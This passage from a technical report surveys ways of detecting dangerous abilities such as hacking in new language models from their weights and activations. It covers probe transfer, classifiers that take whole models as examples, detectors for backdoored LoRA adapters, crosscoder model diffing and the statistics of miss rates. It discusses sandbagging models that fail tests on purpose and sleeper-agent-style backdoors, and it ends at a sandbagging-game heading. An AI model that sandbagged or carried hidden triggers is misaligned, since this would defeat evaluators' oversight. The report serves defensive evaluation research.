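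The transfer rule has a deeper problem when the probe is meant to detect an ability. If the map from target to source were perfect, the carried probe would give each text exactly the score that the source model gives it, so the developer could get the same scores without running the new model. For truth or sentiment this is what the developer wants, because a sentence is equally true whichever model reads it. But abilities differ between models, so the source model's scores can't show whether the new model has the ability.

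Suppose the source model can solve algebra problems but not geometry problems, and the target can solve geometry but not algebra. A probe trained to predict the source's successes scores algebra problems high and geometry problems low. A map fitted on math problems converts the target's activations for an algebra problem into the ones the source would have had, which only requires the target to represent the problem as algebra. The transferred probe therefore wrongly predicts that the target can solve algebra problems but not geometry problems.

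Fitting the map only on neutral text reduces this risk, because the map is not fitted to the source's responses to the problems in question. But maps fitted on ordinary prose also work badly on code and mathematical notation, where a developer would most want to use them. A developer can check for the problem by scoring the same tasks with the original probe on the source model. If those scores predict the target's successes and failures as well as the carried probe does, the carried probe adds no information about the target. The trivia questions in Sadeghi and Becker's study would suit this test, especially those that one model can answer and another can't.

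## Detectors that take a whole model as one example

A probe fitted on one model can't learn what separates models with an ability from models without it, and transferring the probe to another model doesn't change this. The alternative is to train a classifier on many models, each with one label. This classifier outputs one prediction per model instead of a score per prompt. Most published detectors of this kind target hidden behaviours or the subject of a model's training, and few target an ability.

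### Models in place of prompts

A developer who wanted such a detector for hacking would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Build a collection of models that can hack and models that can't. Every model family needs both kinds. If all the able models came from Qwen and all the others from Gemma, the classifier could succeed just by recognising Qwen.
2. Turn each model into a list of numbers of the same length. The numbers can come from its weights, from its responses to a fixed set of inputs, or from the difference between its activations and those of its base model on such a set.
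3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the list.
4. Test the classifier on a family that was absent from the training set. A random split puts close relatives on both sides, so it only tests whether the detector works on more models of the same kind.

Making the models takes the most compute, so researchers mostly use small networks or fine-tuning adapters. Even an adapter can have 20 million weights, far more than the number of models in any collection. A linear classifier trained on all the weights could fit any set of labels, so the choice of how to describe each model to the classifier matters a lot.

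In some work on models that interpret other models, each example is a prompt rather than a whole model. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training only on questions about sentiment, phi-2 was about 75% accurate at telling whether Llama was lying. Adding questions about emotions and languages to the training set lowered this to about 50%, no better than guessing. The experiment shows that a model from one family can learn to interpret activations from another. It doesn't show transfer to a new model, because the activations came from Llama in both training and testing, and it tested for a behaviour, lying, rather than an ability.

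### Different weights, same function

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and its output is 3 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. Written as a list, its weights are $(2, -1, 3, 5)$. Swapping the neurons along with their connections changes the list to $(-1, 2, 5, 3)$, but the output stays the same for every $x$. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and a classifier trained on raw weights would treat each order as a different network.

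*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes three ways to keep a classifier from depending on the order of a network's neurons. Researchers can treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links, which removes the order, but graph classifiers are slow and need a lot of memory. They can build a classifier whose layers respond the same way to every order, which is faster but takes careful design for each new architecture. Or they can add reordered copies of each network to the training set, so that the classifier learns to ignore the order.

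Atkinson tried the last approach on 60,000 small image networks. They all started from one pretrained network with 1.2 million weights. Atkinson reset the last 400,000 weights and trained each network to recognise one of 1,000 categories. Atkinson then trained a transformer to predict the category from the retrained weights. The correct category was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time. This rose to 86% when the transformer's training set included up to 400 reordered copies of each network.

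A classifier can also succeed by using simple statistics of the weights, such as how widely they vary. To check for this, Atkinson shuffled the neurons of some test networks without moving their connections, which ruins the networks but barely changes those statistics. Accuracy dropped but stayed well above chance, so the classifier was relying partly on patterns that remain after a network stops working. The same test would be a good control for a capability detector, since a ruined network should get a low score.

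Adapters have a related problem. The usual kind, called LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ changes the file but not the model. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each adapter by the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$, which is essentially the same for every pair of matrices that produces the same $\Delta W$. When the raw matrices were used instead, most of the method's advantage disappeared.

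Neuron order matters much less when all the models come from one ancestor, because they start with their neurons in the same order and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) tested this on two groups of 500 small image networks. One group started from the same network, which had made a single pass through some training data, and the other started from separate random weights. Each network then learned 25 of 50 categories, and a linear classifier used its weights to predict which 25 it had learned. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.4% of the time in the first group and 50.2% in the second.

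The classifier's accuracy on models descended from one ancestor fell from 84.4% to 72.4% when the researchers added models from three other ancestors to its training set. Their final method therefore uses a separate classifier for each ancestor, and it can't handle a model from a new one. This may be acceptable for searching a public repository, since 20 ancestors account for half of the roughly 250,000 models they examined on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't help a developer who had just trained a new base model.

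### Backdoors

Much of the work on classifying whole models has been about backdoors, which are triggered behaviours like those of sleeper agents. Backdoors aren't abilities, but researchers can insert them easily and know for certain which models have them.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes an early detector that uses only a model's outputs. The researchers train many small models, some with backdoors, and give them all the same inputs. A two-layer network then learns to recognise the backdoored models from their outputs. Randomly chosen inputs may not help, because a backdoored model behaves normally on most of them. The method therefore also uses gradients to adjust the inputs during training, so that the two kinds of model are easier to tell apart. The order of a model's neurons doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect the outputs. If used to detect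 capabilities, however, the method would be another behavioural test, which a sandbagging model could fail on purpose.

More recent detectors examine the weights of adapters. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 normal and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier that told the two apart nearly perfectly in most settings. They report that it also worked on kinds of attack, fine-tuning methods and adapter sizes that were not in its training set.

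In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described each adapter with only 20 numbers. They took four weight matrices in one layer and computed five statistics for each, such as the size of the adapter's change to the matrix and how much of that change lies in its strongest component. For each of three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they fitted a detector on 400 normal and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

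These were three separate detectors, though, and the test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training adapters. Across more than 2,000 adapters from the three families, the statistics depended more on the family than on whether the adapter had a backdoor. The most informative statistic also differed by family. In Llama it was how extreme the individual weight changes were, with an average AUROC of 0.98, but the same statistic scored only 0.79 in Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that a new family would need its own labelled adapters.

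The signature may vary even within a model family. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested similar statistics on 34 adapters for a smaller Qwen model. The average size of the weight changes had an AUROC of 0.98, whereas size was the weakest statistic for Qwen in the earlier study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, at about 0.61. Measures of how concentrated the change was in a few components scored only 0.52 to 0.64, compared with 0.83 for the closest measure in the earlier study. The studies used different triggers and tasks, and the later one covered every layer instead of one, so any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

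The best statistic in the later study measures how much the size of the change varies from one weight matrix to another. It separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones perfectly. Only four of the 34 adapters were clean, but a useless statistic would put those four together at one end of the ranking about once in 23,000 tries, so luck probably doesn't explain the result, even with 19 statistics to choose from. The cut-off is much less certain, because the lowest value for a backdoored adapter was only about 1% above the highest for a clean one. A clean adapter trained with different settings might well fall on the wrong side.

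For some properties, researchers can't build the positive examples. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes detectors for adapters that make an image model produce child sexual abuse material. The detectors learn only from harmless adapters, such as those trained on ordinary images of children or of adults. A developer who didn't want to build dozens of models capable of hacking could similarly train a detector on models with harmless programming skills, but would need evidence that it also works for hacking.

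### What a model was trained on

Another group of detectors predicts what a model was trained on. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 4,000 image classifiers, each on a random 50 of 100 categories. Their method multiplies learned test vectors by one layer's weight matrix and uses the results to predict which categories a classifier was trained on. It was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model the classifiers were fine-tuned from, compared with 50% for guessing.

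They also worked with adapters for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They trained each adapter on a few pictures from one category and learned to match its weights with a text description. For categories the method had never encountered, it picked the right description out of 30 about 90% of the time. A user could therefore search for a model by describing what it should draw. Kahana and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar goal for models that recognise a given concept in *Can This Model Also Recognize Dogs?*

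These results come close to detecting an ability, since a classifier trained on pictures of dogs can probably recognise dogs. Horwitz and colleagues call the training categories a proxy for what a model can recognise or generate. But the labels came from the training data, not from testing the models, so a model that learned its categories badly would have the same label as one that learned them well.

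Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, did something similar for language models. They fine-tuned three base models on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming, making three versions of each base model per subject, or 45 models. They gave each model five uninformative prompts, such as an instruction to "please provide a response", and took the final-layer activation at the last token. They then subtracted the base model's activation and averaged over the prompts to get one vector per model. These vectors resemble the activation differences that Minder and colleagues used to audit one fine-tuned model, but are used to compare many models.

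To measure how well the vectors grouped the models by subject, the researchers used the silhouette score. For a model whose average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A model whose average distance was 2 to its own group and 5 to the next closest group would score 0.6. The vectors averaged 0.61, compared with −0.04 for the adapters' raw weights. When the versions for each subject were trained with different learning rates, the vectors' average fell to 0.38.

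The vectors also worked to some extent across two closely related base models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 0.39. Models with activations of different lengths can't be compared this way, so for Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to a set of sample continuations. This recovered four of the five subjects, with a score of 0.32.

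These groups reflect training subjects, and a model fine-tuned on 3,000 mathematics problems isn't necessarily better at mathematics than its base model. Xu and colleagues tried one application that depends on performance. An existing method combines 20 randomly chosen adapters to solve a new task. When they made sure the 20 included the adapter closest to the task, average accuracy on 26 reasoning tasks rose from 34.3% to 36.3%. When they chose the 20 closest adapters, it fell to 30.3%, possibly because similar adapters interfere with each other. An adapter's similarity to a task is therefore only a rough guide to what it can contribute.

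### Predicting a measured score

Han and colleagues used test results as labels, which is closer to what a developer wants. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, using many different training settings, and measured each adapter's accuracy. They then trained a transformer to predict that accuracy from the weights. On adapters it hadn't seen, its predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured accuracies. Methods that used the raw matrices reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.92.

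Unterthiner and colleagues had already predicted the accuracy of neural networks from their weights in 2020. The result for Llama is impressive, but it covers one base model and one task. The reported errors and correlations imply that the adapters' accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points. Since only the training settings differed, the predictor may have learned to recognise training that had gone badly, and little about science ability itself. Llama-3.2-3B can presumably answer many of these questions without an adapter, so a low score could also mean that poor training had damaged an ability the model already had.

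The same approach did much worse at predicting which emotions appeared in the training data of other Llama adapters, with an AUROC of 0.61. It reached 0.90 when predicting facial features in the training data of image adapters. Han and colleagues also used the network trained on science scores, without further training, to find adapters for other tasks. It was almost perfect at finding adapters for a harder set of science questions, but for grade-school mathematics it did worse than comparing the raw weights.

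Atkinson studied a much simpler ability, keeping track of whether a count is odd or even. He trained tiny networks of 5,000 weights to recognise strings made up only of the letter "a". Some networks accepted strings of any length and others only strings of even length, which requires this ability. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from their weights, but it needed more than 100,000 example networks to do so well. Nobody could build that many large language models. Atkinson also points out that researchers usually get the labels by training the property into a network, because if they had another way to tell which networks have it, they wouldn't need the detector.

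### How many models are enough

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 20 models that can hack, and it detects all 20. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it misses a share $p$ of such models, and the 20 are independent, the chance that it detects all of them is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

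$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

So the detector could miss about one able model in seven. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of models.

| Independent able models, all detected | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 20 models are probably not independent. If they are five fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, the detector may succeed or fail on all five versions together. In that case the developer has only four independent results, and the miss rate on a new family could be as high as 53%. If the versions resemble one another less than that, the answer lies in between. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of examples as

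$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $m$ is the number in each family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 20 models count as about 6.7, and the limit is 36%.

The backdoor studies have the same problem. Each detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found all 50 backdoored test adapters, which puts an upper limit of about 6% on the miss rate for more adapters of the same kind. But the adapters used only two types of trigger, so the result is much weaker evidence about a third type. The researchers never applied a detector outside the model family it was fitted on, so the result is no evidence about how well the detectors work on a new family.

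More prompts don't make up for a shortage of models. Suppose the developer averages a probe's scores over $n$ prompts in each of $k$ able models, to estimate the average score of able models in general. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{kn}}$$

where $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation between prompts within a model. If these are 0.1 and 0.3, then 20 models with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 0.023. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 per model only lowers it to 0.022, but doubling the number of models lowers it to 0.017. With a single able model, the developer can't even estimate $\sigma_M$, however many prompts the model answers.

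## What a detector built on older models can miss in a new one

Testing a detector on hundreds of older models puts an upper bound on its miss rate only for similar models. The detector can miss an ability in a new model if the model uses a different algorithm for the same task, or if no older model had the ability. It can also miss an ability that depends on many steps if it reads only one of them, or if the developer lacks the inputs that would make the signature appear.

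### Two algorithms for the same sum

The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered does modular addition by adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some similar networks use a different algorithm. They call the angle-adding algorithm the clock and the other one the pizza. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

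The clock algorithm adds 10 and 3 on a 12-hour face by adding their angles. The 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is on the same line but much further from the centre.

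The two algorithms therefore score a possible answer $c$ differently:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the angle between one number and the next, 30° in the example. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 and 0.97 for 6 and 7. For 10 and 4 the distance is zero, so the algorithm can't give an answer. Networks make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One pizza network got 33% of sums right with a single circle and 91% with three, while the complete network got them all right.

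A clock detector may miss a pizza network, depending on what it measures. Both kinds of network arrange numbers in a circle, so a detector that tests only for the circle would detect both. One that compares outputs with the clock formula would find only a partial match in a pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its outputs and the pizza formula about 99%. A developer who had set a 90% cut-off using clock networks would have wrongly concluded that this network can't add.

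Small design choices determine which algorithm a network learns. Networks with constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict criterion. Networks without circles could also reach perfect accuracy.

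Other researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one trained network of each kind and examined the neurons just after the attention layer, where the two algorithms should diverge. The neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc in both networks, as expected from the pizza algorithm, and the researchers concluded that the clock doesn't occur in practice. But the score for the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two input numbers in the pizza network and hardly at all in the clock network.

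*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. It describes one general procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set. On this view, clock and pizza circuits carry out the same procedure in different ways. A detector for the general procedure might recognise both, but a detector for the disc would still miss some networks. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them first, the neurons formed a doughnut shape that needs four dimensions, whereas the disc needs two.

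### Different circuits in language models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in the random seed used in training. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

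For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from a sentence with a different answer and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other models two. With a stricter threshold of 95% success, the number varied between two and three even among models that differed only in random seed. In one model, it went from two to three and back during the second half of training while accuracy stayed the same. A difference of one head may be slight, since a set can fall just short of the threshold. But a detector that requires exactly two heads would miss some models that are as capable as the ones it detects.

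Larger differences appear between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters from different families reach the same ability through different mechanisms. Mechanisms can also differ within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took several versions of the same task and looked for the circuit (the set of connected components that does the task) in each one separately. A circuit found on one version often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another.

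A detector built on circuits can fail at either level of detail. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons stay much the same from one example of a task to the next. But removing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task about as much as the original task, so a detector built on it might report almost any ability as present. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples, so a detector built on those could easily miss the ability.

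The way a model learns something can also change its internal signature. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied this for refusal, which is a behaviour and not an ability. They trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to refuse harmful requests by three methods. One used example answers, another used examples that also reason about whether a request is harmful, and the third used mainly pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each method gave a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Training on reasoning gave the most distinctive direction in all three families. In Llama and Qwen, it also made the refusal signal rise gradually through the layers, but with the other two methods the signal peaked partway through.

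The models didn't learn to refuse equally well, which may explain some of these differences. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama complied 34% of the time after training on example answers, 7% after training on reasoning and 1% after training on pairs. The result still fits with *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which found that a base model's refusal direction generally fails to steer its fine-tuned versions. If abilities behave the same way, a detector fitted on models that learned to hack from worked examples could miss one that learned to hack through training on reasoning.

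### Abilities without precedent

A detector learns from the differences between its positive and negative cases. If no older model has the capability, there are no positive cases, and the developer can only fit a detector for something related.

Suppose a developer takes two measurements of each older model. Models that can exploit known kinds of software flaw average 2 higher than the others on the first measurement, and the second measurement is the same for all the older models. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, so the detector gives the second measurement no weight. If a new model can exploit an unfamiliar kind of flaw through a mechanism that affects only the second measurement, it gets the same score as a model that can't exploit anything.

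A detector built on older models can miss how a new model performs even an ordinary skill, such as rhyming. Ma and Rui tested where models store a rhyme, and only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the line break. A detector built on the other models would have had no examples of a rhyme being planned there.

A developer could instead look for the component skills, such as reading machine code or tracking how a program uses memory. Older models may already have these skills without being able to combine them into an attack, in which case the detectors would fire on both old and new models. Translating the new model's activations into an older model's space doesn't help either, because the translation can only capture what the older model represents.

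Ordinary tests have a similar limit. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out that because people write these tests, they cover only risks that someone has already thought of. But people can write a behavioural test that no existing model passes, such as a difficult hacking task, and give it to each new model, whereas they can't fit a detector to a success that hasn't happened yet.

### Abilities spread over many steps

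Most detectors read the activations from one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. Breaking into a computer system may take thousands of tokens and dozens of commands, and success can depend on small improvements in each step. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. A detector that reads one step may give similar results for both models.

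The ability may also come from something other than skill at the individual steps. If the first model learns to notice its mistakes and retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes 82% of attacks. A detector for skill at the steps would give it the same score as before, because only its habit of checking changed.

A model can also work out an answer in writing and then use that text to continue. A detector that takes its reading at the end of the prompt does so before this reasoning starts, which may be why Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. Tools put part of the ability outside the model. For example, a model connected to a program that scans software for flaws may be able to carry out attacks that it couldn't carry out alone, even though its weights are unchanged.

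Reading every step would catch some of what a single reading misses, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly fires on 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will fire at least once in 87% of harmless 200-step runs. The developer would need to train a detector that combines evidence across the whole run, using complete runs by models with and without the ability.

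### Inputs that bring out the signature

A model's activations depend on its input, so a model that can exploit a rare flaw in a network protocol may show no sign of that ability while summarising a news article. Minder and colleagues did find traces on unrelated text, but these mostly depended on narrow training data. A developer therefore needs inputs that call for the ability. For an advanced attack, this may mean software with a flaw that only an expert could find.

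He and colleagues give a formula that shows how serious this problem is. They ask how many trials it takes to establish a claim about the inside of a network. Let $D$ be the average information per trial that distinguishes the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim is false, given the best available choice of trials. Any test that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

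$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials, where the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose that models with the ability show its signature on at least one test input in 1,000, and models without it never do. $D$ is then about 0.001, and with $\alpha$ set to 5%, a developer needs about 3,000 inputs with no sign of the signature before calling it absent. If the ability leaves no trace on any of the available inputs, $D$ is zero, and no number of trials is enough.

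He and colleagues built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs had identical probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. Testing the outputs at that delay could not tell the networks apart, but recording a single unit inside them distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Internal recordings can therefore settle questions that behavioural tests can't, provided the researcher records the right part.

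### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder offers a different way to look for new abilities, because it doesn't need a positive case. Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders on checkpoints of one model, but the method also works on two unrelated models. Each feature in the joint list then has one direction in each model. If these directions are $d^A$ and $d^B$, the usual measure of which model a feature belongs to is

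$$R = \frac{\lVert d^A\rVert}{\lVert d^A\rVert + \lVert d^B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means only model A uses the feature, a value near 0 means only model B does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

A standard crosscoder tends to miss features exclusive to one model, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average $R$ of only 0.89. The researchers therefore set aside 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 features in advance to rebuild only Llama's activations and 5% to rebuild only Qwen's, while the rest could rebuild both.

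The comparison has four steps.

1. Run both models on the same web pages and conversations and pair up their middle-layer activations. The models split text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in the other. The researchers match the stretches of text and use the activation at the last token of each.
2. Train the divided crosscoder on 100 million pairs.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly, and flag any that might matter for safety.
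4. Steer the model with the flagged features to see whether they change its behaviour.

To check that the shared features correspond, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, rewrote it in terms of shared features, and added the result to Qwen. Qwen then flattered users in much the same way. They also tested the method on artificial data in which they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. The divided crosscoder found more of these concepts than the standard one, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

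They had no such answers for real models, so they scored exclusivity indirectly. They fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to carry a feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Another language model, Claude, then compared the two effects and gave the feature the top score of 5 if they were quite different. The divided crosscoder's exclusive features got that score more often than the standard crosscoder's.

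With this method, the researchers found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further, and found a feature in the OpenAI model that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. All of these features concern a model's inclinations rather than its abilities. Suppressing the copyright feature made the model try to recite the text, but it mostly produced invented material.

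The word "exclusive" can mislead. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features labelled exclusive didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Each exclusive section also has a preset size of about 6,500 features, and training will presumably fill much of it however many real differences there are. The exclusivity score can also make a shared feature look exclusive if the linear map translates it poorly. The researchers stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents something. Llama may understand the Communist Party's positions perfectly well without having a direction that matches Qwen's.

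Two models with the same skill but different algorithms could therefore each have "exclusive" features for it. The reverse error could occur if a new model hacks by combining features that the older model also has, because the exclusive sections would then contain nothing about hacking.

Repeated training runs produced the most prominent features fairly consistently. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, which differed in random seed or in the size of the exclusive sections, and American exceptionalism appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. A developer looking for a narrow skill would therefore need several runs, and even then might miss it. Anthropic describes the method as a screening tool rather than a complete solution, and says it hasn't yet applied it to frontier models. The method could still be useful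 for capabilities, because if a feature in the new model responded to exploit code and had no counterpart in the old one, the developer would know where to try elicitation.

### Whether a list of features could prove absence

Sharkey and colleagues describe the hope of going further than screening and using a complete list to show that a dangerous ability is absent. In its strongest form, the argument is that a model can't do a task without some internal computation that does it. If researchers have accounted for every computation in the model, and none could do the task, alone or in combination, then the model can't do it. This would hold even for a sandbagging model, because the argument doesn't rely on the model's answers. It would also cover new abilities, because an unfamiliar item would appear on the list as something to investigate.

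Proofs of this kind are possible for small claims. He and colleagues checked all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and established that, by their measure, no pair carries the answer to the Mary and John task. Checking every set of ten heads would take more than 700 trillion combinations, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

Current dictionaries also leave out a good deal. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained 82% of the variation in their activations, at one layer of each model. The missing 18% could contain almost anything, and even a much smaller gap could include a feature for a rare skill. Suppose such a feature is active on one token in a million, and accounts for as much variation there as a typical token has in total. Leaving it out would lower the share explained by only 0.0001 percentage points. An even rarer feature may never appear in the dictionary's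 training data. A feature active on one token in a billion has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 100 million tokens.

Even a complete list of a model's features would not prove that a capability is absent, because the list would not show how the model uses them. A model that can exploit a memory error and a model that can only explain one may both represent buffers, pointers and missing length checks. They could differ in how later layers combine these features over the many steps of an attack. To prove absence, researchers would also have to describe the connections between features and show that no combination of those connections produces an attack.

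Even proof that a network lacks a known mechanism doesn't show that it lacks the capability. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which an ordinary attention layer can do, but Zhong and colleagues' networks with constant attention can't multiply that way. Before anyone had described the pizza algorithm, a researcher could have proved that these networks lack the clock's mechanism and concluded that they can't add, although they add perfectly.

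## Deciding whether a newly trained model has the capability

Suppose the developer whose new model solved four of 50 hacking tasks also has a detector, built on older models, that gives each model a single score. To decide from that score whether the new model has the ability, the developer needs a cut-off, the detector's error rates on models like this one, and an estimate of how likely the ability was before they ran the detector.

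### Why a good AUROC doesn't supply a cut-off

A developer can't use a detector's AUROC to choose a cut-off, because the AUROC is the same whichever cut-off is used. Suppose the scores of older models without the ability are normally distributed, and the scores of models with it are too, with the same spread but an average 2.56 standard deviations higher. The detector's AUROC is then 0.965. A cut-off halfway between the two averages detects 90% of models with the ability and gives a false alarm on 10% of those without it. A stricter cut-off that reduces false alarms to 1% detects only 59%.

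If every score in the new model's family is 1.28 standard deviations lower, the AUROC is still 0.965, but the halfway cut-off detects only 50% of the models that have the capability. Tsatsos found a similar shift in the other direction, with harm probes flagging more harmless prompts on distilled models although their AUROCs had hardly changed.

To correct the cut-off, the developer would need the labels that the detector was supposed to replace. These would be scores from versions of the new model known to have the ability and versions known to lack it or, if the detector scores tasks one at a time, a record of which tasks the new model can do.

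### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Suppose the developer estimates a 5% chance that the model can hack, given its low test score and what is known about similar models. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have the ability. A detector that flags 90% of models with the ability and 10% of models without it would flag 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models would be able to hack, so a flagged model has about a 32% chance of having the ability. Five of the 860 unflagged models would also be able to hack, so an unflagged model has about a 0.6% chance.

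In general, with a prior probability $p$, a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}, \qquad P(\text{able} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

If the detector flags only 50% of the models in the new family that have the capability, and its false-alarm rate stays at 10%, a model it doesn't flag has a 2.8% chance of having the capability, given a prior of 5%. The table gives the results for three priors.

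| Prior | Alarm, 90% detection | Silence, 90% detection | Alarm, 50% detection | Silence, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 21% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | 68% | 19% |

The difference between a 0.6% and a 2.8% chance that the model has the capability can change whether elicitation is worthwhile. Suppose that releasing a model with the capability without safeguards would do 100 times as much damage as thorough elicitation costs, and that elicitation would reliably find the capability. Elicitation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the capability is above 1%. If the detector doesn't fire, the developer would skip elicitation at a detection rate of 90%, where the remaining chance is 0.6%, but go ahead with it at a rate of 50%, where the chance is 2.8%.

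The developer doesn't know the detection rate on the new model, and even the rate on older models is uncertain if few of them had the capability. A developer who thinks the detector is equally likely to still work, flagging 90% of models that have the capability, or to have failed, flagging only 10%, should use the average, 50%. Doubt about whether the detector transfers therefore makes a negative result much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

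### The sandbagging auditing game

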